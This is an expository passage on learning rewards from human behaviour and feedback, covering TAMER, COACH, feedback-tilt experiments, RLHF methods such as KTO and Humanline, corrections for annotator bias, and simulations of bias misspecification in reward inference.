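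The crash of March 2020 shows how hard it is to separate risk tolerance from beliefs. Giglio and colleagues report that the average investor's estimate of the chance of a stock market disaster (a fall of more than 30% within a year) rose from 4.3% to 7.9%. Among the most optimistic third of investors, the share of the portfolio held in stocks fell from 68% to 64%, but their own trades lowered it by only about one point, so falling prices probably account for most of the change. A learner that assumed that beliefs stayed constant and that investors chose every change in their stock share would attribute all four points to lower risk tolerance.

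Updating the learner's beliefs from surveys can make its estimate of risk tolerance less accurate. In April 2025, after the United States announced wide-ranging tariffs, the average expected return on stocks over the next year fell below zero. Under the formula, anyone who expects a negative return and still owns stocks has negative risk aversion, meaning she would pay to take risks. More likely, she had not yet acted on her new beliefs, or she was investing for longer than a year; the average expected return over ten years was still positive.

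## How do reference points and a tilt towards praise affect human feedback?

Drivers, attackers and investors reveal what they want through their own actions, whereas a trainer can watch an agent act and praise or criticise it. A score of +1 or −1 in this evaluative feedback already has the form of a reward. In experiments, however, people usually praise more than they criticise, and they judge an action partly by how well the agent has been doing lately. An agent that treats their scores as rewards can end up avoiding the goal they are trying to teach.

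### How TAMER learns from live feedback

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that lets people train an agent without programming. In a typical experiment, the trainer presses one key for praise and another for criticism, and presses faster to give stronger feedback. TAMER then works in three steps.

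1. It assigns each key press to the agent's recent actions. People take a fraction of a second to react, so TAMER divides the credit among the actions they could have been responding to.
2. It fits a model that predicts the feedback for each action in each state.
3. It picks the action with the highest predicted feedback.

The last step ignores everything after the next action, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor d to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely uses a value below 0.9. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that other systems trained by people also tended to use low values, and traced this to how people give feedback.

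### More praise than criticism

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could send Sophie any score from −1 to 1 at any time. On average, 69.8% of a person's scores were positive. Sophie's progress doesn't explain this, because 16 of the 18 gave mostly positive scores even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was performing worst. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or stopped criticising it because it seemed to take no notice. Fifteen people also rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, apparently as a hint about what to pick up next rather than a judgment of what Sophie had done.

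Knox and Stone examined 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism in total, and the other person gave equal amounts. The 46 included eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

The robot's appearance may also affect feedback. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, and half of the recordings showed clear failures. The average ratio of praise to criticism was 2.65 when the robot had a cute face with large eyes and 1.71 when it had a plainer one. This is weak evidence that cuteness has an effect (p = 0.061 in a one-sided test), but people praised both robots more than they criticised them.

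### Why an agent may circle instead of finishing

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step towards a goal and −0.5 for every step back. A step back followed by a step forward earns +0.5. Reaching the goal ends both the task and the feedback. An agent that adds up all future feedback without discounting can therefore earn an unlimited total by stepping back and forth, so it never reaches the goal.

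Discounting prevents this only if it is heavy. An agent one step from the goal can finish for +1, or it can step back and forth forever for a total discounted reward of (d − 0.5) / (1 − d²), where d is the discount factor.

| Discount factor d | Value of finishing | Value of circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited |

Circling becomes the better choice when d exceeds about 0.82. At d = 0.99, the trainer would have to praise the final step about 25 times as strongly as an ordinary one to make the agent finish.

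Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. They used the feedback model of each of the 19 people who had trained the car as a reward function for new agents. With d = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with d = 0.99, 18 did. The agents that failed generally collected more predicted praise than those that reached the top of the hill.

The original trainers had taught agents with d = 0 and might have taught far-sighted agents differently, so Knox and Stone had 42 online participants train a robot in a 30-square maze, with d set between 0 and 1. The robots again did worse as d increased, even though the trainers adapted. At d = 0 every trainer gave more praise than criticism, while at 0.99 and above most gave more criticism than praise. Even so, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained a loop with positive total feedback. The seven trainers who avoided such loops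 all gave less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of criticism.

Feedback can contain loops with a net reward even without a general tilt towards praise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Participants responded to 24 moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). Their average response was close to zero, at −0.03, yet 36 of them gave feedback containing a loop with a net reward. The danger is therefore criticism too weak to cancel the praise within a loop, whatever the overall balance.

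### Short horizons, restarts and other remedies

TAMER's short horizon prevents an agent from pursuing future praise, but also from learning the goal of the task. The trainer has to teach the right action in every situation, and if something blocks the usual route, the agent can't use the goal to work out a different route.

An alternative is to change how the task ends. Knox and Stone sent the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal, and let it count feedback from later attempts. If each step towards the goal earns +1, repeatedly finishing now earns an average of 1 per step, while circling earns only 0.25. With 107 new trainers, robots with any d below 1 did about equally well.

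Far-sighted robots also learned more about the goal. Of the 19 that Knox and Stone's participants trained successfully with d = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten squares off the usual route. Nine found another way when an obstacle blocked that route. No robot with d below 0.9 did so.

Restarting doesn't help if the trainer praises steps in both directions. In the dog experiment, 16 of the 39 people tended to reward any step along the path, including steps away from the house. If each of these steps earns +1, walking back and forth earns as much reward as finishing.

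The far-sighted robots also recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, which takes too much computation to be practical in a large environment. When Knox and Stone used a method that mostly updated nearby squares, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that praise made familiar squares look better than unvisited ones, which started with a value of zero, so the robot stayed where it was. Starting with higher values would encourage exploration, but the robot would then seem to ignore its trainer. Knox and Stone recommended short horizons for practical applications and left far-sighted learning to research.

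A designer could also make all feedback negative, so that the agent learns to end the task quickly. This works only if every possible ending is a success. A car that loses points at every step might learn to crash if that is the quickest way to stop losing them.

Eggers and colleagues tried correcting the tilt towards praise directly. Their version of TAMER randomly turns praise into criticism when a trainer seems too generous. In a small test in a simple game, with two thirds of the feedback positive, it scored higher than ordinary TAMER but did not achieve a positive score within ten attempts. The method also requires the true reward to detect excessive praise, and there is little need for a trainer when the true reward is already available.

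### Judging an action against recent behaviour

In prospect theory, the same outcome can be a gain or a loss depending on the reference point. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found a similar effect in trainers, who appear to use the agent's recent behaviour as a reference point. Online participants taught a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In its first two attempts, the dog crossed the forbidden squares, took a safe detour or took the shortest safe route. In the third attempt, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that detour.

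They propose that such feedback resembles the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the agent currently tends to take. Suppose the shortest safe route is worth 10 to the trainer, the detour 6 and the forbidden route 0. The table compares the resulting advantages with the average feedback people gave on a scale from −50 to 50.

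| Dog's first two attempts | Advantage of the detour | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden route | +6 | +9.8 |
| Detour | 0 | −18.3 |
| Shortest safe route | −4 | −10.8 |

People praised the same step after bad behaviour and criticised it otherwise, which a fixed reward for that step cannot explain. The advantage doesn't fit exactly either, because a dog that kept taking the detour should have received neutral feedback, but it received about as much criticism as the dog that had got worse (the difference was not significant). People seem to have judged the dog against both its past behaviour and a fixed standard of what it should do.

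### What happens to praise as the agent improves

If feedback equals the advantage, praise for a good action shrinks as the agent takes that action more often. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one 0, and the agent picks the good one with probability p. The advantage of the good action is 10 · (1 − p), which falls from 9 when p is 0.1 to 1 when p is 0.9. A learner that treats feedback as reward would conclude that the action had lost most of its value. A learner that knows p could divide the feedback by 1 − p and recover the difference of 10 in both cases.

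This correction requires trainers to judge the agent's ability accurately, which they may be able to do. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 37 people trained a single virtual dog over eight game days. Their ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with how reliably it behaved. Praise for correct steps declined over time, but it stayed positive even on the two days when the dog made no mistakes. On those days, a correct step had zero advantage. Dividing the remaining praise by a number close to zero would make the action seem enormously valuable.

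Thomaz and colleagues found that people scored Sophie more often as training went on, apparently because they could see that their feedback was working. The study measured how often people gave feedback, not how strong it was, so praise for each action may still have weakened. But the result shows that designers of a learner can't assume people will give feedback less often over time.

### COACH

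MacGlashan and colleagues built the idea into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). TAMER learns to predict feedback, whereas COACH uses each piece of feedback to adjust the agent's policy directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and θ are the policy's parameters. ∇π is the direction in which changing θ makes the action more likely, α is the learning rate, and f is the feedback. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often.

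If feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under the same assumption for a variant that also applies feedback to earlier actions.

COACH can also tolerate a trainer who adds the same bonus to the score of every action in a given state, because the bonus cancels out on average. In a short session, though, it may still strengthen whichever action the agent happens to try. A trainer who is lenient only about mistakes causes a lasting error, because that bonus favours the wrong actions.

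MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that had a camera and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several skills.

TAMER failed partly because weak praise can cancel the effect of earlier strong praise. Suppose rapid key presses have trained it to predict a score of 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. A single +1 for staying still lowers the first prediction, and if it falls below 3, the robot starts to move. With COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay.

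The comparison favoured COACH because the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used techniques that suit it, including fading praise. It shows that COACH can work with a skilled trainer, but not how COACH compares with TAMER when ordinary users do the training. COACH also needs an estimate of the trainer's reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that just over one second worked for its trainers and task.

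### What silence means

COACH learns nothing when a trainer gives no feedback, and Knox and Stone's maze robots counted silence as a score of zero. But a dog owner who gives treats for good behaviour and otherwise does nothing is using silence as criticism. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) classified 227 online training sessions by when people gave feedback.

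| Strategy | Usual response to correct actions | Usual response to wrong actions | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | praise | silence | 125 |
| Balanced | praise | criticism | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | silence | criticism | 6 |
| Inactive | silence | silence | 3 |

In their observation model, the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ₊ if she thinks the action was correct and μ₋ if she thinks it was wrong. The probability of silence is therefore

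The value is (1 − ε) · μ₊ + ε · μ₋ after a correct action and ε · μ₊ + (1 − ε) · μ₋ after a wrong one.

A reward-focused trainer with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 stays silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones. If the agent initially gives an action an even chance of being correct, silence raises the probability that it was wrong to 86%. If a balanced trainer stays silent 10% of the time after both correct and incorrect actions, silence carries no information about whether the action was correct.

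Loftin and colleagues developed two learning algorithms from this model: SABL, which is given the trainer's strategy, and I-SABL, which infers it during training. In their user studies, both could learn with less feedback than methods that treat feedback as numbers.

The model offers another explanation for the tilt towards praise. When the reward-focused trainer described above responds, her feedback is positive 90% of the time if half of the agent's actions are correct, and still 73% of the time if only one in five is. She judges every action by the same standard, so the tilt doesn't come from generosity. In Ho and colleagues' dog experiment, participants had to respond to every move and the tilt disappeared, which fits this explanation. But the experiments differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

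### Is feedback a reward or a message?

Ho and colleagues argue that people use praise and criticism to communicate which actions are right, and expect the learner to understand them that way. They describe a learner that considers every behaviour the teacher might want and uses Bayes' rule to find the ones that best explain the feedback. This learner takes praise for a step to mean that the step was correct. It gains nothing by repeating the step, so loops of praised steps do no harm.

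Because treats and shocks might seem more like incentives than words do, Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, half of whom could give only physical rewards and punishments and half only spoken ones. Positive loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people who gave physical feedback and 35 of the 40 who gave spoken feedback. People receiving feedback seem to interpret it in a similar way. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one.

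The simplest version of this theory, in which praise means "correct" and criticism means "wrong", conflicts with MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that the same step can earn praise or criticism. The advantage model doesn't explain why people continue to praise behaviour that the agent has already mastered. A model of trainers probably needs both a fixed standard and a reference point that moves with the agent's progress.

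Recent work has not settled how to combine them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still relies on the 2017 experiment for treating feedback as an advantage. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that people often gave different ratings to behaviours that earned similar rewards, unlike simulated raters. It suggests that people have preferences that the programmed reward leaves out, but a shifting reference point could produce the same pattern. The paper also cites a review of methods for learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested on people other than their authors.

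If feedback is a message about the right behaviour, it does not directly measure how much the trainer values each outcome, but a learner can still estimate rewards from it. Loftin and colleagues show how to combine their model with IRL, so that the learner looks for the reward function that makes the trainer's feedback most probable. Their model ignores how strong the praise or criticism is, and, as with demonstrations, many reward functions may fit the feedback equally well.

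## Can annotators' biases be corrected when training language models?

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score, to annotators' choices between two answers to the same prompt. With only two options, A and B, the Boltzmann model becomes

P(A is chosen) = σ(β · [r(A) − r(B)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. If a shared bias leads 75% of annotators to choose the worse answer, the reward model scores that answer 1.1/β higher than the better one, and the language model learns to write it.

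Some researchers shape the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) to match human perception as CPT describes it. This may improve training, but it does not identify or remove annotators' mistakes. Other researchers look for judgments that are probably biased and give them less weight.

### KTO and the value function

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss based on the CPT value function. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs no reward model and no comparisons, only a label of good or bad for each answer. For an answer y to a prompt x, it defines an implied reward

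r = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π is the probability that the model in training writes the answer, and π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training. The implied reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average implied reward of the answers that the model would now write. The loss for each labelled answer is

- λ_D · [1 − σ(c · (r − z₀))] if the label is good
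- λ_U · [1 − σ(c · (z₀ − r))] if the label is bad

The logistic curve σ replaces Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 power function, whose exponent made training numerically unstable. The curve is still S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses, and c sets how quickly it flattens. (The paper uses β for c, but it is not the rationality parameter.) The weights λ_D and λ_U replace the loss-aversion coefficient. Making every answer more likely doesn't reduce the loss on good answers, because the reference point rises too.

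The researchers mainly compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. KTO did as well as DPO or better for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it beat DPO even when the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good answers. They also altered parts of the loss to see which mattered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school maths problems and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

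| Training method | School maths | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, concave for gains and losses | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, bad answers weighted twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good answers weighted twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The reference point and the S-shape helped, but loss aversion did not. Doubling the weight on bad answers, which is close to the 1992 value of 2.25, lowered the score on the reasoning tasks by 22 points. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, though they expect that giving bad answers more total weight would suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

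### Humanline and probability weighting

KTO leaves out probability weighting. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add it in *Humanline* to explain why online training usually works better than offline training. Online training scores fresh answers from the model as it learns, while offline training uses a fixed set of answers and is much faster. They suggest that fresh answers come closer to what people think the model is likely to write, and that people exaggerate the chance of unusually good or bad answers, as they do with gambles. Their method changes offline training in two ways.

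1. Every few steps, the reference copy receives the weights that the model had one step earlier.
2. For each token (a word or part of a word), the method divides its probability under the model by its probability under the reference copy. It keeps this ratio between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss.

The second change, called clipping, comes from the 1992 weighting function. Any complete answer has a tiny probability p, for which the function is roughly p^γ, and this approximation can be applied token by token. To imitate people's perception, a program would reject tokens at random, comparing each token's ratio with a threshold drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters γ and 1. Clipping uses a fixed threshold instead. The random threshold becomes fixed only when both parameters of the distribution grow without limit, whereas γ is below 1 for most people. The final method therefore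 doesn't use the human value of γ, and Liu and colleagues chose the clipping limits that worked best.

In following instructions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained online beat a stronger model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as one trained offline did. Updating the reference copy closed most of this gap, but clipping was needed to close the rest. With one training algorithm, the new method was also over six times faster than online training. In mathematics, a smaller model reached the same accuracy, 59.3%, when fresh answers were collected 64 times less often.

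### Do annotators follow prospect theory?

These gains show that the losses work well, but they are weak evidence about annotators. Neither study fits CPT to annotators' choices and predicts new ones, which would be the direct test. In both, the "outcome" is a ratio of model probabilities that no annotator sees, and KTO's reference point depends on a model that may not have existed when the annotators worked. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

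Many of the labels did not come from people either. The models scored in the table were trained on synthetic feedback. Humanline's instruction-following data came from a reward model, and its maths data came from checking final answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception might still matter in mathematics because the reasoning is in ordinary language, but improved optimisation is a simpler explanation. We also can't assume that CPT describes artificial annotators. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) offered lotteries to seven language models and found that CPT fitted five of them acceptably, with estimates of λ for those five ranging from 0.01 to 4.

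KTO's S-shaped curve can limit the effect of wrong labels, a benefit unrelated to psychology. Where the curve is flat, an answer hardly changes the model. With c = 0.1, an answer whose implied reward is 50 units from the reference point has less than 3% of the influence of one at the reference point. If an answer is labelled good but the model gives it an extremely low probability, the label may be wrong, and the answer has little effect on training.

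This protects against random errors, but not against a bias that most annotators share. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A, while the original model is 100 times as likely to write B as A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with c = 0.1 (and the matching setting in DPO), the best model under DPO still favours B, while the best model under KTO always writes A. By the same theorem, if a shared bias leads 75% of annotators to prefer a wrong answer, the best model under KTO always writes that answer.

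### Lowering β for suspect judgments

Horter and colleagues try to discount such judgments before they reach the language model. Other researchers have fitted one β to each type of feedback, but here every comparison has its own. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the reward model then uses

β = σ(k · (θ − D)).

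In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a comparison with D = 0.3 has a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05. This curve is so steep that the method comes close to deleting every comparison above the threshold.

The researchers tested the new method on a large set of multiple-choice questions covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, and marked the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons. After training on these labels with the new method, the language model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time. It had scored 42.4% before training, and scored about 1.7% when trained with a fixed β. The new method's score was 82.7% when biased and correct labels were equally common, and 53.5% when there were five biased labels for each correct one.

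A fixed β fails because it gives every label the same weight. When two answers have equal scores, each comparison pushes the scores apart in proportion to its β. If a question has three biased labels and one correct one, the correct answer comes out ahead only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label. A β that depends on the question but not on the chosen answer fails for the same reason, since all four labels share it. On a smaller set of questions, this question-dependent β scored 9.4%, no better than a fixed β, while a β based on the chosen answer scored 54.6%.

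### How much depends on the judge?

The method works where the judge can already recognise the biased answer. Compared with a fixed β, it raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time.

Overall, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation questions. Always choosing the answer the judge considered less biased would have been right just as often, well above the trained model's 67.6% on the test questions. Horter and colleagues do not compare their method with training directly on the judge's choices, so it is unclear what the human labels contributed.

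The researchers also used questions with known answers to correct the judge and to choose k and θ. For each type of bias, they tested the judge on 20 such questions and reversed its scores if it was systematically wrong. In ordinary annotation, nobody knows which bias, if any, lies behind a choice, and many questions about tone or helpfulness have no agreed answer. If the judge and the annotator disagree on such a question, the judge may be the one that is wrong, which is partly why the researchers raise the risk of paternalism.

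LLM judges have biases too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Duricic (2026) gave eight language models a text together with an earlier score, and seven of them shifted their own ratings towards that score. In a classification task with real industry data, seeing a wrong label made the models abandon 10% of their correct judgments. A judge that can see which answer the annotator chose might be swayed in the same way.

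The labels in Horter and colleagues' experiment were also artificial rather than produced by annotators who actually fell for the biases. Their results show that training can succeed despite known errors if the judge is good, but not how common such errors are in real data.

### Correcting a bias that has a direction

Even with a perfect judge, lowering β discards information instead of correcting the bias. Suppose an annotator values answer A 0.5 units more than B, but a bias adds 1.5 units to B. With a true β of 1, she picks B 73% of the time. A learner that models the bias can subtract the 1.5 units and recover her preference for A. A learner that sets β near zero learns almost nothing from her choices. If it sets β to 0.5 and has no other evidence, it infers that B is better by 2 units, which is even further from the truth than the 1 unit it would infer with β at 1.

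Anchoring in ratings is a bias whose direction researchers can estimate. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed ratings of machine translations, which online workers had scored on a 100-point scale in batches of 100. They modelled each score as

score = constant + m · previous score + g · true quality + noise.

If workers judged each translation on its own merits, m would be zero. It was 0.03 for reliable workers and 0.19 for workers whose ratings had failed quality checks. A learner could use these numbers to correct for the previous score's influence. If that score was two standard deviations above the worker's average, the learner would subtract 0.06 standard deviations from the next score if the worker was reliable, and 0.38 if the worker's ratings had failed the checks.

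Among reliable workers, however, the pull fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last. The estimates may be slightly low, because the measure of true quality was the average score from at least 15 workers, who had all seen the translations in the same order. Averaging only partly removed the effect. With one worker per translation, those that followed a highly rated translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one, and with 15 workers the gap was still 0.12.

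In two tasks with only two possible labels, the effect was reversed. When accurate workers judged which of two events came first, their odds of giving a label were 43% lower if they had just given it. They may have expected the labels to alternate, or judged each item by contrast with the one before. A correction estimated from ratings would make these labels worse.

Mathur and colleagues recommend showing the items to each worker in a different random order. The influence of earlier items then varies between workers and averages out like noise, so nobody has to know its size or direction. Data that have already been collected can only be corrected statistically. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010) had already proposed such a correction for rating scales in general in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*. They argue that people cannot rate on an absolute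 scale and use recent experience as a reference point. The effect also occurs outside paid annotation, and Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019) studied it in millions of Yelp and Amazon reviews in *Decision contamination in the wild*.

Random ordering doesn't help when the anchor is a suggestion from an AI system. Online workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) anchored on a language model's suggestions in a deliberately ambiguous task. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too heavily on an assistant's verdict when it came with a confidence level or with evidence and reasoning. The suggestions also influence some people more than others. According to *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more of its mistakes. Applying the same correction to everyone would overcorrect the sceptics.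 Some agreement with a reliable assistant is also sensible, so a learner should not remove it as bias.

### Overconfidence and changes in the rater's state

There is less evidence about overconfidence. It is one of the eight biases in Horter and colleagues' smaller dataset, but again the biased answers were constructed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several other biases that could affect raters, including risk aversion and a tendency to agree, but takes them from general psychology instead of measuring them in annotation. A plain choice between two answers doesn't record how sure the annotator was, so a learner can't distinguish an overconfident annotator from one who is simply mistaken.

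*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined real annotations in two datasets and found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Choosing which annotators to discount can therefore change what a model learns, but these reversals do not show which verdicts were right. The removed annotators may also have held different values.

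Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material could also alter which answers annotators prefer. In their model, the reward of an answer depends on the annotator's state, and the training data mix judgments from different states. Suppose annotators prefer a measured reply to an emotionally reassuring one 60% of the time when calm, but only 30% when strained. If half of the judgments come from strained annotators, the measured reply wins only 45% of comparisons, and the reward model ranks it below the reassuring one.

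Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not change this result, and checks for agreement between them could miss it. But the shift is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a plan for testing it, and note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and less from ranking answers. Preference datasets rarely record an annotator's workload or what she saw earlier, so a learner has little data for estimating the direction of the shift.

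## What happens to the inferred reward when the assumed bias is wrong?

A learner that corrects for a bias has to assume which bias a person has and how strong it is. If either assumption is wrong, the correction can distort the inferred reward. This distortion is hard to measure in real people because nobody knows their true rewards. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people with known rewards and biases, and checked what different learners inferred from their behaviour.

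### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

An unbiased planner can work out the value of each state with the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + d · V(s′)], where the sum is over every next state s′.

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, r is the reward for that step, and d is the discount factor. A state's value is the expected reward of the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Chan and colleagues model each bias by changing one part of this equation.

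| Bias | Part that changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | the choice of the best action | better actions are more likely, but not certain |
| Illusion of control | P, raised to the power n and rescaled | with n = 2, an 80% chance seems like 94% |
| Optimism | P, multiplied by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescaled | with ω = 1, an even chance of an outcome worth one unit more seems like 73% |
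| Prospect bias | r | large rewards shrink and losses weigh more |
| Extremal bias | the sum of present and future reward | the most intense moment matters most |
| Myopia | d, or the number of steps planned ahead | later rewards count for too little |

The prospect bias replaces a positive reward r with log(1 + r) and a negative one with −c · log(1 + |r|), where c corresponds to λ. It covers only part of CPT, since it has no probability weighting and applies to each reward separately, with a reference point of zero.

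### What the simulations found

The main test used 20 random problems, each with ten states and two actions per state. Three of the states paid rewards, and each reward could take four values, which made 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so approximation could not cause any errors. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A learner that considers all 64 equally likely has a log loss of about 4.16.

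The learner would sometimes have done better to keep its prior, and this happened when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice. For example, in a small grid world, a myopic person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't consider a larger, distant one. The Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the Boltzmann learner. Even confusing two kinds of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, did less harm than assuming Boltzmann choice.

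The third finding was that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the learner models it correctly. In a simulated driving task, four possible reward functions differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four, so the learner learned almost nothing about which one she had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if she cared a lot about speed, so her behaviour gave the learner about as much information as the answer to a yes-or-no question.

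Noise in a person's choices can also help a learner infer their reward. Suppose one action has a reward of 1, 2 or 3 and the other has a reward of 0. A rational person always takes the first action, whatever its exact reward. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, so a learner that knows β can infer the reward from a long record of choices.

For each bias, Chan and colleagues compared the most informative strength with rational behaviour, which has no strength to adjust. The comparison therefore shows how informative each bias can be at best, but real people's biases may not have that strength. The best setting for the illusion of control was n = 0.1, which makes an 80% chance seem like 53%. A person with this setting underestimates her control, which is the opposite of the illusion.

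### Why the prospect bias was the exception

In the random problems, the prospect bias was the only bias that did not improve on rational behaviour for inferring rewards at any strength. A person with this bias acts exactly like a rational person whose rewards have been squeezed. Squeezing can change the point at which she switches from one action to another, but it doesn't necessarily make her behaviour vary more with her rewards.

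For example, suppose a person can take a sure reward of 1 or a 40% chance of a prize worth 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the learner doesn't know which. A rational person gambles if the prize is worth 3 or 4, so her choice narrows the four possibilities to two. With the prospect bias, she values the sure reward at log 2, or 0.69, and the gamble at no more than 0.4 × log 5, or 0.64. She never gambles, so the learner finds out nothing about the prize. If the chance is 60%, compressing the rewards helps the learner instead. A rational person gambles for any prize above 1, while the biased person gambles only for 3 or 4, which splits the possibilities more evenly.

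Optimism can make people react to differences in reward that a rational person would ignore. In the grid world, an optimist risked falling into a hole to reach whichever of two rewards was larger, while a rational person moved away from the hole in both cases. The result for the prospect bias is a reason not to expect loss aversion or utility curvature to make rewards easier to infer. The simulation left out probability weighting, so it didn't test whether that has an effect.

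### Fixed or fitted β

Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 in their Boltzmann learner. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead estimated β from behaviour. Their simulated people first gave five demonstrations under each of four known reward functions. The learner chose the β that made these demonstrations most probable, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more.

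Fitting β in a Boltzmann model, instead of using the default of 1, reduced regret when people were myopic or had the extremal bias, but not when they were optimistic or pessimistic. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the fitted model can approximate many biases. However, it often did much worse than a learner that knew the true bias, and they did not test the prospect bias.

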